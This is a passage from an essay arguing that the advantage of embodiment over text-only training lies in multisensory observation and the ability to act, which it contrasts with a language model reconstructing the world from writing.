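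The best case for embodiment combines this with the other differences. Someone who moves through a kitchen observes it continuously, including the dull parts. Sight, touch and hearing all provide information about the same plate and tend to go wrong for different reasons, so they help in the same way as the independent reporters who made the weather identifiable. Each movement is also a small intervention, and the person perceives its result within a fraction of a second. A text-trained model has to reconstruct all this from what people thought worth writing. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, and conclude that learning about the senses from language alone may be possible in the limit but is inefficient.

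A body still learns about the world only through signals. A robot with one blurred camera that it cannot move could have less information about a river than a good library contains. Skill at a task does not by itself measure knowledge of the world, since a person who becomes paralysed can no longer wash dishes but still knows what happens when a plate slips. The advantages of a body come from the variety of its observations and the freedom to test them, and a system can have more or less of both.
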